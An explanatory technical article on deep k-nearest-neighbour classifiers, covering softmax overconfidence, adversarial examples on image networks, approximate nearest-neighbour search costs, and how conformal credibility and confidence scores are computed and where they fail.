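# Deep k-Nearest-Neighbour Classifiers and Layerwise Conformal Credibility

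## Why a classifier needs a second opinion on its own predictions

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most neural classifiers also output a number that looks like a degree of certainty, but it can be close to 100% when the answer is wrong, and even when no class on the list is right. A deep k-nearest-neighbour classifier (DkNN) checks a neural network's predictions against the network's training examples and uses them to compute a different number. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduced the method and tested it on images.

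### Layers, representations and softmax

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each of the 28 × 28 = 784 pixels in a small greyscale image. Each layer takes the list from the layer before it, computes weighted sums of the entries, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list of activations is that layer's representation of the input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the known labels of many thousands of examples. In an image network, the early representations typically capture shapes and colours, and later ones combine these into parts of objects. By the last hidden layer, the classes are usually far enough apart for a simple rule to separate them.

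That simple rule computes one score per class, called a logit, and then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and its last hidden layer produces two numbers, (1, 2), where a real one would produce hundreds. Each class has a pair of weights: (0, 1) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (−1, 0.5) for horse. For each class, the network multiplies the two numbers by the matching weights and adds the results, which gives scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse. The network predicts "cat", and its softmax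 confidence, the largest class probability, is 0.67.

If the same network is given a photograph of a teapot, the three probabilities must still sum to 1, so at least one of them is a third or more. Softmax can't assign any probability to "none of these". It also depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10, which one might hope to get from a picture that matches every class badly, produce the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

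Giving each class a separate yes-or-no output avoids competition between classes, which can inflate confidence on unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease, includes a network of this kind for this reason. The logistic function used in these outputs turns a low score into low confidence; a score of −8, for example, becomes 0.0003. But nothing forces an unfamiliar input, such as a teapot, to get low scores.

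The exponential makes the problem worse because it grows so fast that small additions to the scores change the output a great deal, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. If the representation in the example triples to (3, 6), the scores become 6, 3 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" rises from 0.67 to 0.95.

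Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem concerns networks that use the replace-negatives-with-zero function (ReLU) or a close relative. Take almost any input, multiply all its values by a large enough factor, and the softmax confidence in some class approaches 1. Such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, within each. An input that moves straight outward eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the gaps between the class scores keep growing. (The proof needs one mild condition, that no two classes have identical weights within a region.)

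Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested the construction on images by scaling up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then projecting the result back into the range of valid images. For networks trained in the ordinary way on four datasets, at least 98.7% of these images still received more than 95% confidence.

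### Inputs from outside the training data

The teapot is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) applies the term to inputs that differ significantly from the training distribution, such as those from classes that never occurred in training. Papernot and McDaniel use it more broadly to include digits rotated by 45 degrees, even though these digits belong to classes the network can predict.

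Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then gave it letters in computer typefaces. Its softmax confidence averaged 92% on the letters and 91% on random noise. Hein and colleagues got a lower figure with a different pair of datasets. Their network, trained on photographed house numbers, averaged 73% confidence on pictures of animals and vehicles, compared with 98% on house numbers.

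Softmax confidence can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when its average is high. Detection only requires unfamiliar inputs to score lower than familiar ones, and they mostly do. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one; guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 85% for digits against letters, despite the 92% average confidence. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports AUROCs of 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures, and finds that methods designed for detecting unfamiliar inputs typically add only 1 to 5 points. Any alternative, including DkNN, should be compared with this baseline.

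Low confidence is also hard to interpret because it can have different causes. A classifier should split the probability between two classes when a digit is halfway between a 1 and a 7. It should also have low confidence in a picture of a shirt, because nothing in the training data resembled it. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings from about a decade of papers, several of which claim that softmax can reflect ambiguity but never unfamiliarity. The figures from Pearce and colleagues suggest that this claim is too strong, since a score that didn't reflect unfamiliarity at all would give 50%.

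Pearce and colleagues also found that when softmax fails, extrapolation of the kind in Hein's theorem matters less than overlap, where the last hidden layer places some unfamiliar images among the representations of training images. This overlap is a side effect of learning the task well, because a network trained to tell digits apart tends to discard whatever does not help with that, including many of the features that identify letters. If two inputs have the same final representation, no calculation on it can separate them, but their representations in earlier layers may still differ.

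### Confident wrong answers

Classifiers make even ordinary mistakes with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit-recognition network misclassified only 1.69% of its test images, but its average confidence on those errors was 86%.

A deliberate search can find meaningless images that a network classifies with near certainty. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) randomly mutated images and kept whichever ones raised a network's confidence. Within 50 generations they had patterns resembling television static that a digit-recognition network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. Static was less effective against a larger network with 1,000 classes of everyday objects. After 20,000 generations, only 45 classes had an image that scored above 99%. Images composed of regular patterns fooled this network more effectively, with a median confidence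 of 88%. A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, so a distinguishing feature can be enough. Many of the patterned images contained such a feature, like a baseball's red stitching on white, without the rest of the object.

An adversarial example is a real input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the altered image be close to the original under some chosen distance measure and that the classifier's label for it be wrong. The best-known case, recounted in *Adversarial Examples* (2018), is a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a perturbation too faint for the eye to notice, the same network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

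Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a method for making such perturbations that takes little compute. It determines whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. They argue that this works because many tiny changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, the shift can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the score moves by 7, which after softmax changes that class's odds against any other by a factor of about 1,100. In one test on handwritten digits, with a much larger shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

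The weakness does not depend on training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks (a standard design for images) with random weights. They proved that for a typical input $x$ of $d$ numbers, an adversarial example very probably lies at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, and that a single step of gradient descent finds one. For an image of 10,000 numbers, this distance is on the order of 1% of the image's magnitude. The proof covers two-class networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU.

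NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes a history of published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. It calls for testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Papernot and Frosst point out in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that an attacker can often choose how confident the classifier will be in its wrong answer, so a threshold on softmax confidence would soon fail such a test.

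### Classifying by nearest neighbours

The softmax formula uses the final representation and the weights. The training examples shaped those weights, but the formula doesn't use the examples themselves. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier uses them directly. It stores the labelled examples, finds the k closest to a new input, and predicts the most common label among those k.

Take an unknown animal that weighs 3 kg and has ears 3 cm long, and five stored animals:

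| Stored animal | Weight (kg) | Ear length (cm) | Straight-line distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 8.1° |
| Dog | 5 | 3 | 2.0 | 14.0° |
| Dog | 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 16.4° |
| Cat | 7 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.4° |
| Dog | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 24.4° |

With k = 1 and straight-line distance, the prediction is "cat". With k = 3 it is "dog", by two votes to one. A single odd example can determine the prediction when k is small, while a large k obscures local detail. With k = 5, every input is classified as "dog" because dogs are the majority of the stored set.

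The distance measure matters as much. The last column gives the angle between the two points as seen from the origin, which depends only on the proportions of the two measurements. Cosine similarity, the measure in the original DkNN, ranks neighbours the same way. The three nearest animals by angle are the two cats and the lighter of the two short-eared dogs, so the prediction for k = 3 flips back to "cat".

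Nearest neighbours are an attractive check because anyone can look at the examples behind a prediction, but they do not automatically solve the teapot problem. An elephant also has three nearest neighbours in the table, however far away they are, and straight-line distance classifies it as a dog, two votes to one. Hein and colleagues proved that a classifier whose scores decay with distance from the training points gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from all those points. A plain vote does not have this property, and the only warning it can give is disagreement among the neighbours.

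For images, it is also difficult to choose what to measure the distance between. Raw pixels are a bad choice because a digit shifted a few pixels sideways can be farther from the original than a different digit is. Measuring distance between a trained network's representations of the images is more promising.

### The proposal of 2018

Papernot and McDaniel combined the two techniques with three aims: confidence, interpretability and robustness. By confidence they meant a score that drops when the training data do not support a prediction. Interpretability comes from the neighbours, which a person can inspect. Papernot and Frosst give the example of a doctor who sees which past medical records a diagnosis is based on, and so does not have to either trust it blindly or dismiss it.

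Robustness was the most ambitious of the aims, but DkNN offers only a chance to notice an attack. The hope was that an adversarial image would have neighbours from its true class at early layers and from the wrong class at later ones, and that this mismatch would reveal the attack. Papernot and Frosst say explicitly that the underlying network does not change and that they do not claim to have made it robust.

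For a new input, DkNN finds the k training examples whose representations are closest to the input's at each chosen layer, and predicts the label that these neighbours best support across all the layers. It then compares the neighbours' disagreement with that found for labelled examples held out of training to produce a credibility score between 0 and 1.

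## Finding the nearest training examples at every layer

DkNN uses a network trained in the ordinary way. After training, Papernot and McDaniel run every training example through the network once more and store the example's representation at each layer, together with its label. The label comes from the dataset, so a training image that the network misclassifies still counts towards its labelled class.

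A new input then goes through the same network. At each layer, a search finds its k nearest training examples and collects their labels, keeping repeated labels. The searches are independent, so the neighbours at one layer may be entirely different images from those at the next.

Suppose the network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses has three layers, and k is 5. A photograph of a cat might produce these labels:

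| Layer | Labels of the five nearest training examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | cat, dog, horse, dog, cat |
| 2 | cat, cat, dog, cat, cat |
| 3 | cat, cat, cat, cat, cat |

Eleven of the 15 labels are "cat". The second half of the algorithm uses the other four to work out a credibility score.

"Closest" here means the highest cosine similarity. For two representations $u$ and $v$ with lengths $\|u\|$ and $\|v\|$, this is

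$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Tripling a representation, which inflated the softmax confidence in the earlier example, doesn't change its cosine similarities, so its neighbours stay the same. But because cosine similarity ignores length, an unusually short or long representation can't serve as a warning sign.

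### The networks of 2018

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on three image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes). Their networks were small even for 2018. Each had three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position, followed by an output layer. The GTSRB network also had a 200-unit layer before the output. They chose k = 75 using a grid search over parameter values.

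| Dataset | Accuracy of the network alone | Accuracy of DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |

The differences are too small to count for or against the method. On MNIST, 0.1 points is about ten test images. Using neighbours did not make these networks better classifiers, so any advantage of DkNN has to come from what the neighbours' labels show about individual predictions.

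### What an exact search costs

The cost follows from the layer sizes. In the MNIST network, the first layer applies 64 filters at 14 × 14 positions, and the second applies 128 filters at 5 × 5 positions. With 60,000 training images and four bytes per number, the stored representations take up this much space:

| Layer | Numbers per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 12,544 | 3.0 GB |
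| Second convolutional | 3,200 | 0.77 GB |
| Third convolutional | 128 | 31 MB |
| Output | 10 | 2.4 MB |

The total is 3.8 GB, about 80 times the size of the images themselves, and the first layer accounts for 79% of it.

An exact search compares the new input with every stored example. This takes one multiplication per stored number, or about 950 million in all, which is about 110 times the roughly 8.6 million needed to run the image through the network. A graphics processor can still do the search in milliseconds, but the amount of computation grows with the size of the training set and of the representations, and both have become much larger since MNIST.

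Specialised exact search methods are faster than comparing the query with every stored vector when the vectors have few dimensions, but not when they have many, as Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Faiss library*. Large collections therefore call for approximate search, which may miss some of the true neighbours.

### Locality-sensitive hashing

A locality-sensitive hash function assigns each vector to a bucket, and nearby vectors share a bucket more often than distant ones. The search computes exact similarities only for the stored vectors that share a bucket with the new input.

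The simplest such function for angles draws a random plane through the origin and records which side of it a vector is on. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees land on the same side with probability 1 − θ/180, which is 0.9 for vectors 18° apart and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. One plane barely narrows the search, but 20 planes define about a million buckets. Vectors at right angles then share a bucket about once in a million cases, and vectors 18° apart do so with probability 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. Using ten independent sets of planes raises the probability that vectors 18° apart share a bucket at least once to 0.73, so the search would still miss more than a quarter of these close neighbours.

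Papernot and McDaniel used a more efficient method from Andoni, Indyk and colleagues (2015), *Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance*. It rotates the vector at random and finds the coordinate axis, in its positive or negative direction, that lies closest to the result. A rotated vector of (0.2, −0.9, 0.4) goes into the bucket for the negative second axis. With $d$ dimensions there are $2d$ buckets. Two vectors of length 1 at straight-line distance $\tau$ share a bucket with a probability that, leaving out lower-order terms, behaves like

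$$d^{-\tau^2/(4-\tau^2)}$$

The exponent's magnitude is 1/7 for vectors 41° apart and 1 for vectors at right angles, so near and distant pairs become easier to separate as $d$ grows. The method also checks the next most likely buckets so that it doesn't need many separate tables. For the vector above, the first of these is the bucket for the positive third axis.

Andoni and colleagues tuned the method to find the single nearest neighbour at least 90% of the time. It was then 76 times faster than a full comparison on about a million random vectors, and about 700 times faster on 268 million. DkNN retrieves 75 neighbours, and the search is more likely to miss the farther ones because the chance of sharing a bucket falls with distance. *Falconn++* (2022), a later refinement, notes that when the nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, the method has to check very many buckets to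 find most of them.

### What approximate search gives up

The standard measure of an approximate search's accuracy is recall, the share of the true k nearest neighbours that the search returns. But DkNN's score depends only on the neighbours' labels, so a wrong neighbour doesn't change the score if it has the same label as the true neighbour it replaces.

In *ANN Search*, Dimitropoulos (2026) tested how much missing some of the true nearest neighbours reduces label agreement. He took the 100 nearest training images of each test image, replaced 60 of them with the next-nearest ones, and counted how many of the 100 shared the test image's class. Compared with exact search, the count fell by 2.6% on MNIST and 5.7% on SVHN. Distances were measured between raw pixels rather than representations. The replacements were also the nearest available, so a real index with the same recall could do worse.

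Average recall can also hide poor results for individual inputs, which matter more to a method that scores inputs one at a time. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned several common indexes to an average recall of 0.99, but 5% to 19% of ordinary queries still fell below that figure. When the queries came from a different distribution than the stored data, such as text used to search for images, 51% to nearly 100% fell below it. They also counted tags among the results, much as DkNN counts labels, and the five most common tags changed for up to 27% of queries.

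This is a problem for DkNN because it is meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The harm may be limited, since search errors replace near neighbours with more distant ones, which probably have more varied labels, and that would make an unfamiliar input look more suspicious. Still, an index tuned on familiar images may not search equally well for unfamiliar ones.

Loh and Lee address this with an index that guarantees that the probability of recall falling below a chosen target is no higher than a chosen limit. The guarantee holds for each query separately, whatever distribution the query comes from. For single queries, the index takes about 2.5 times as long as a popular index tuned to 0.99 average recall. The guarantee assumes that queries do not depend on a random rotation inside the index, so an operator who expects attacks would have to keep that rotation secret.

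### Current search libraries and larger models

Random hashing is no longer the usual choice. Douze and colleagues report that methods that divide the space at random perform significantly worse than those that fit the divisions to the data. One such data-fitted method groups the stored vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the query. Another method, HNSW, links each vector to others nearby and moves from link to link towards the query until no linked vector is closer. According to Dimitropoulos, HNSW is now the default index in several major databases. Search libraries can also compress vectors, to as little as one bit per number. Any of these methods could replace the hash tables of 2018, since DkNN needs only a list of neighbours from the search. They also work with cosine similarity, because once every vector is divided by its length, straight-line distance ranks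 neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity.

A larger model might be an image transformer with 24 layers, each producing 1,024 numbers for each of 196 patches of the image. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1,281,167 training images. Storing all their representations in full would take about 25 TB, and an exact search would need about 6 trillion multiplications per input, roughly 100 times as many as running the model itself.

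Averaging over the patches makes the problem manageable by reducing each layer to 1,024 numbers per image. The total falls to 126 GB, or about 4 GB at one bit per number. An exact search at full precision would take about half as many multiplications as running the model. Averaging also discards the positions of features in the image, which may matter at early layers. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar approach in an interactive tool that runs a nearest-neighbour classifier at each layer. The tool combines approximate search with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the representations vary most.

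No library makes the full method feasible for a large language model's original training data. A model with 60 layers of 8,000 numbers each, stored at two bytes per number, would need about 10 million terabytes to hold the representations of 10 trillion words or word fragments of training text. The practical option is to store only the representations of the much smaller labelled set for the classification task.

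### Which layers, and how many neighbours

On clean images, the neighbours' labels become more uniform with depth. Papernot and McDaniel counted the distinct labels among the 75 neighbours at each layer, and the number fell from the first layer to the last.

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) measured a related trend in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*. For 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, they checked how often the single nearest neighbour's label matched the network's prediction. On MNIST, the labels matched for 96.2% of images at the first layer and 99.8% at the last. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, the share rose from 32.8% to 88.1%.

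The CIFAR-10 result is a problem for using every layer. At the first layer, two thirds of ordinary photographs had a nearest neighbour from a class other than the predicted one. Disagreement there is weak evidence that an input is unusual, yet DkNN weights all layers equally, so an uninformative layer adds noise to the total. This problem is hard to see on MNIST because even raw pixels are almost enough to classify digits.

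Using only the last layer would remove much of the noise, but also much of the reason for using DkNN. At that layer, the representation of an unfamiliar image can overlap with those of training images, in which case neither its nearest neighbours nor its softmax score would show that it is unfamiliar.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) used only one intermediate layer. They kept the 2018 MNIST architecture and k = 75, and chose the third convolutional layer as a compromise between accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack. Nearest neighbours at that layer classified 98.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.6% for nearest neighbours on raw pixels. Using one layer removes the comparison between layers, but this layer has only 128 numbers per image, so it needs less than 1% of the full method's storage and exact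 search is easy.

The large number of dimensions in early layers also causes problems. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) notes that the many dimensions of learned representations distort the distances between them. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances from a point to its successive neighbours tend to become almost equal, so small, irrelevant differences determine which examples are selected.

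The value of k should be large enough to give a fine-grained score, but well below the number of training examples in the smallest class. With four layers and k = 1, the number of neighbour labels that disagree with a prediction can only range from 0 to 4, which is too coarse for a useful score. With k = 75, it can range from 0 to 300. But if a class has only 50 training examples, at least 25 of the 75 neighbours at every layer must come from other classes, even for a typical member of that class. The best k therefore depends on the dataset, and there is no reason to expect that 75 will work as well on a problem with thousands of small classes as it does on digits.

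### Neighbours as explanations

Papernot and McDaniel tried to use neighbours to explain why a ResNet, a popular type of image network, gave the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium. The example came from Stock and Cisse's (2017) work on racial bias, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*.

Stock and Cisse had found that 55% of ImageNet's basketball training images showed at least one white person and 53% showed at least one Black person. They then sorted images of the class by how easily a small adversarial change altered the network's prediction. Among the images whose predictions were hardest to change, 78% showed a Black person and 44% a white person. Among the easiest, the figures were about 20% and 90%. They also collected pairs of similar photographs that differed mainly in skin colour. The network classified every picture with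 a Black person as "basketball" and gave the others different labels.

Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten basketball images closest to the Obama photograph at the network's last hidden layer. Seven showed Black players and three showed white players. Many also showed a ball in the air, similar in colour to the football in the photograph and often near the top of the picture. Cropping out the football changed the prediction to "racket", and the nearest images from that class all showed white tennis players, typically on grass, dressed in white and with one hand raised. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the ball had contributed to the basketball prediction, perhaps in addition to skin colour.

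The cropping supports that conclusion better than the neighbours do. It changed the prediction while the man in the picture stayed the same, so his skin colour can't have been sufficient for "basketball", but it may have contributed. Cropping also altered the framing and removed some of the background, so the ball's role is uncertain too. A cleaner test would edit out only the ball, then separately change only the man's skin colour.

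The neighbours are weaker evidence than they look. Papernot and McDaniel searched only within the predicted class, so the first search could return only basketball pictures, even if images from another class were closer. The seven Black players are not surprising, because if 53% of the images in the class show a Black person, ten drawn at random would include seven or more such images about 23% of the time. The neighbours also share many features with the photograph, including the ball, the pose and the clothing, and nothing indicates which of these the network relied on.

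Sorting out such features is hard even when the right answer is known. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) describes a basketball classifier trained on images deliberately skewed towards men and red jerseys. The explanations, which did not use nearest neighbours, mostly highlighted the clothing. They correctly reflected the stronger effect of jersey colour, but the effect of gender was difficult to estimate from them.

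A neighbour might also explain a prediction by being one of the training examples that caused it. To test this, Yadav and Chaudhuri removed between 1 and 20 of the nearest neighbours from the training set for each of 500 test images and retrained the network from scratch. The prediction changed for at most 1% of MNIST images and for 19% to 23% of CIFAR-10 images.

The CIFAR-10 figure is weak evidence that neighbours matter, because removing 20 of them changed no more predictions than removing one. The network's error on the test image also fell in about 70% of cases, whereas removing helpful examples should have raised it. Retraining alone can change predictions, and the experiment had no control in which the network was retrained on the full dataset. Most likely, retraining caused much of the 19% to 23% change in predictions, and the remaining examples usually contained enough information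 to make up for the missing neighbours.

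## From neighbour labels to a credibility score

In the earlier example of a cat photograph, 11 of the 15 neighbours had the label "cat". Whether the four neighbours with other labels are a warning sign depends on the dataset. Four is a lot if most images of the same kind have none, but fewer than usual if most have five or six. DkNN compares this count with the counts for held-out examples using conformal prediction, a general statistical method for judging whether a new example with a candidate label looks like earlier examples.

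### Nonconformity

Conformal prediction needs a nonconformity measure, a number that grows as a labelled example fits the earlier data less well. In DkNN, this is the number of neighbours, summed over layers, whose label differs from the candidate label. For an input $x$, a candidate label $j$ and a network with $l$ layers, Papernot and McDaniel define it as

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{ i \in \Omega_\lambda(x) : i \neq j \}\right|$$

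where $\Omega_\lambda(x)$ is the list of the $k$ neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. For the cat photograph, whose four dissenting neighbours were three dogs and a horse, the nonconformity is 4 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 14 for "horse".

Conformal prediction allows any nonconformity measure, even one that makes its predictions useless. Papadopoulos's *Inductive Conformal Prediction* gives the extreme case of a measure that equals 1 for every example. Every label then fits equally well, so the prediction is a random choice with 0% confidence.

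Another sensible measure uses the distances to the nearest neighbours instead of a vote count. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, add up the distances from an example to its $k$ nearest neighbours with the same label, and divide by the sum for its $k$ nearest neighbours with other labels. A typical example is much closer to its own class, so its ratio is well below 1. An input very far from all the data looks strange under every label, because its distances are all nearly equal and the ratio is close to 1. A vote count can miss such an input because it ignores distance.

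### Calibration without retraining

DkNN can't calibrate its scores on the training examples. The nearest neighbour of a training image is the image itself, at every layer, and training has also fitted the network's weights to that image's label. Training images therefore have fewer neighbours whose labels differ from their own than new images of the same kind do. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe the general problem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. A model overfits its training data, so a new example's score is likely to be higher than the training examples' scores.

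Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, solves this by adding the new input to the training set with a candidate label, training the model from scratch on the enlarged set, and computing the nonconformity of every example, including the new one. This treats the new input the same way as the other examples. But because the true label is unknown, the procedure has to train one model for each candidate label, and repeat this for every new input. On MNIST this would mean ten trainings per image, or 100,000 for the 10,000 test images.

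Split (or inductive) conformal prediction needs only one training run. It sets some labelled examples aside as a calibration set, trains the model on the rest, and computes each calibration example's nonconformity for its true label. The calibration scores then stay fixed because the model does. To test another candidate label, DkNN only has to recount the same neighbours.

Calibration examples can't also serve as training examples. To avoid shrinking the training set, Papernot and McDaniel took the calibration examples from the test data. They used 750 images for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB, which has more classes, and left these images out of the evaluation.

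### P-values, credibility and confidence

Suppose a network with three layers sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, k is 5, and there are ten calibration examples. Their nonconformity scores, in order, are

$$0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 3,\ 5,\ 8$$

The conformal p-value of a candidate label is the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as large as the new input's for that label. If $A$ is the list of calibration scores, then

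$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}$$

DkNN predicts the label $\hat{y}$ with the largest p-value. It also outputs two numbers, which conformal prediction had paired since the 1990s:

$$\text{credibility} = \max_j \, p_j(x) \qquad\qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - \max_{j \neq \hat{y}} \, p_j(x)$$

Credibility is the p-value of the predicted label, and confidence is one minus the p-value of the runner-up. Here are the results for three inputs, with the classes in the order cat, dog, fox:

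| Input | Votes | Nonconformity | P-values | Prediction | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 1, 0 | 1, 14, 15 | 0.6, 0, 0 | cat | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 5, 7, 3 | 10, 8, 12 | 0, 0.1, 0 | dog | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | none | 0 | 1 |

Input A has one dissenting neighbour for "cat", and six of the ten calibration examples have at least one. Input B has eight dissenting neighbours for "dog", and only one calibration example has that many. Input C has ten for every label, more than any calibration example.

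Credibility is a rank, so a value of 0.6 does not mean a 60% probability that the label is correct. Only very low values are a warning, and A's rank is unremarkable. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) states that, in the ideal case where no scores tie and new inputs resemble the calibration examples, the true label's p-value is equally likely to take any of its possible values. About half of all ordinary inputs would then have a p-value below 0.5 for their true label, so a threshold of 0.5 could flag nearly half of the inputs that the system should accept.

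These formulas don't use the network's own output. Papernot and Frosst point out that DkNN can predict a different label from the network, typically when the network is wrong or uncertain. Credibility then applies to DkNN's label. An operator who wants to keep the network's label and use DkNN only as a check needs the p-value of the network's label instead. For example, if the network classified input B as "cat", that p-value would be 0, although the credibility is 0.1.

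### A plurality vote on a new scale

Each layer contributes $k$ labels, so an input has $lk$ votes in total. If $V_j(x)$ of them are for label $j$, the rest are against it, and

$$\alpha(x, j) = lk - V_j(x)$$

More votes for a label mean lower nonconformity, and lower nonconformity can't reduce the p-value. The label with the most votes therefore always has the largest p-value, though other labels may tie with it, so DkNN's prediction is a plurality vote over all the layers. The documentation of scio's *DkNN*, an independent implementation, also describes the plain method as equivalent to counting neighbours per class.

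The exceptions are ties. Two labels can have the same number of votes, as in input C, or different numbers of votes but the same p-value, if no calibration score separates them. For example, with votes of 8, 7 and 0, the first two labels have nonconformity scores of 7 and 8, but both have a p-value of 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel report that equal p-values are uncommon in practice, but such ties are most likely for the inputs that DkNN is supposed to catch, because every label has a p-value of 0 once the winning label has more dissenting neighbours than any calibration example. Software that takes the first of several equal maxima would then choose a label by its position in the list. Comparing the votes directly avoids this unless the votes are tied too.

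Since the vote determines the prediction, the conformal step only rescales the winner's vote count. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) describes credibility this way, comparing the number of neighbours outside the majority class with the same counts for the calibration set. The rescaling is useful because it adapts to the dataset. Suppose the photographs were harder to classify and the calibration scores were 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Input A's 14 votes would then give a credibility of 0.9 instead of 0.6, and input B's seven votes would give 0.2 instead of 0.1. Someone who doesn't know the dataset learns little from a raw count of seven votes, but can interpret a credibility of 0.1, which always means that a tenth of the calibration examples had support this weak or weaker.

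But rescaling doesn't change the order of inputs. If one input's winning label has more votes than another's, its credibility is at least as high. Conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, and *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes that any monotonic transformation of the nonconformity measure leaves the prediction regions unchanged. Counting the share of dissenting neighbours, or the square of their number, would give the same credibility. So DkNN's ability to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones comes entirely from the votes. On a measure such as AUROC, which depends only on ranking, the uncalibrated winning vote count would do about as well, with any difference due to ties.

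### Why confidence fails on outliers

Input C has a confidence of 1, the highest possible value, although its neighbours are evenly divided and DkNN can't choose a label. Confidence is high whenever the runner-up has a low p-value. That happens when one label has good support and the others have none, but it also happens when no label has any support.

Papadopoulos gives the reasoning behind the usual interpretation. If the runner-up's p-value is 0.01, either the predicted label is correct or an event with a probability of at most 1% has occurred. He adds that the argument is informal, because the 1% level is chosen after looking at the data. The argument also doesn't establish which explanation applies. For an outlier, it is the second, because the input came from a different distribution and so looks like a rare event under every label.

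Gammerman and Vovk found a real case among handwritten digits, using a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) that classified a 6 as a 4. The p-values were 1.43% for "4", 1.07% for the runner-up "2" and 0.38% for the correct label "6", so the confidence in the wrong answer was 98.93%. The credibility was only 1.43%, a sign that the prediction was unreliable. Gammerman and Vovk recommend trusting a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not low, and they suggest a minimum credibility of 5%.

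In DkNN, confidence is even less informative, because the vote count keeps it high almost regardless of the input. The runner-up label can't have more than half of the votes, so its nonconformity is at least $lk/2$. Its p-value is therefore no larger than the share of calibration examples for which at least half of the neighbours have a different label from the example's true one. In the worked example, only one calibration score is at least 7.5, half of the 15 votes, so confidence is always either 0.9 or 1.

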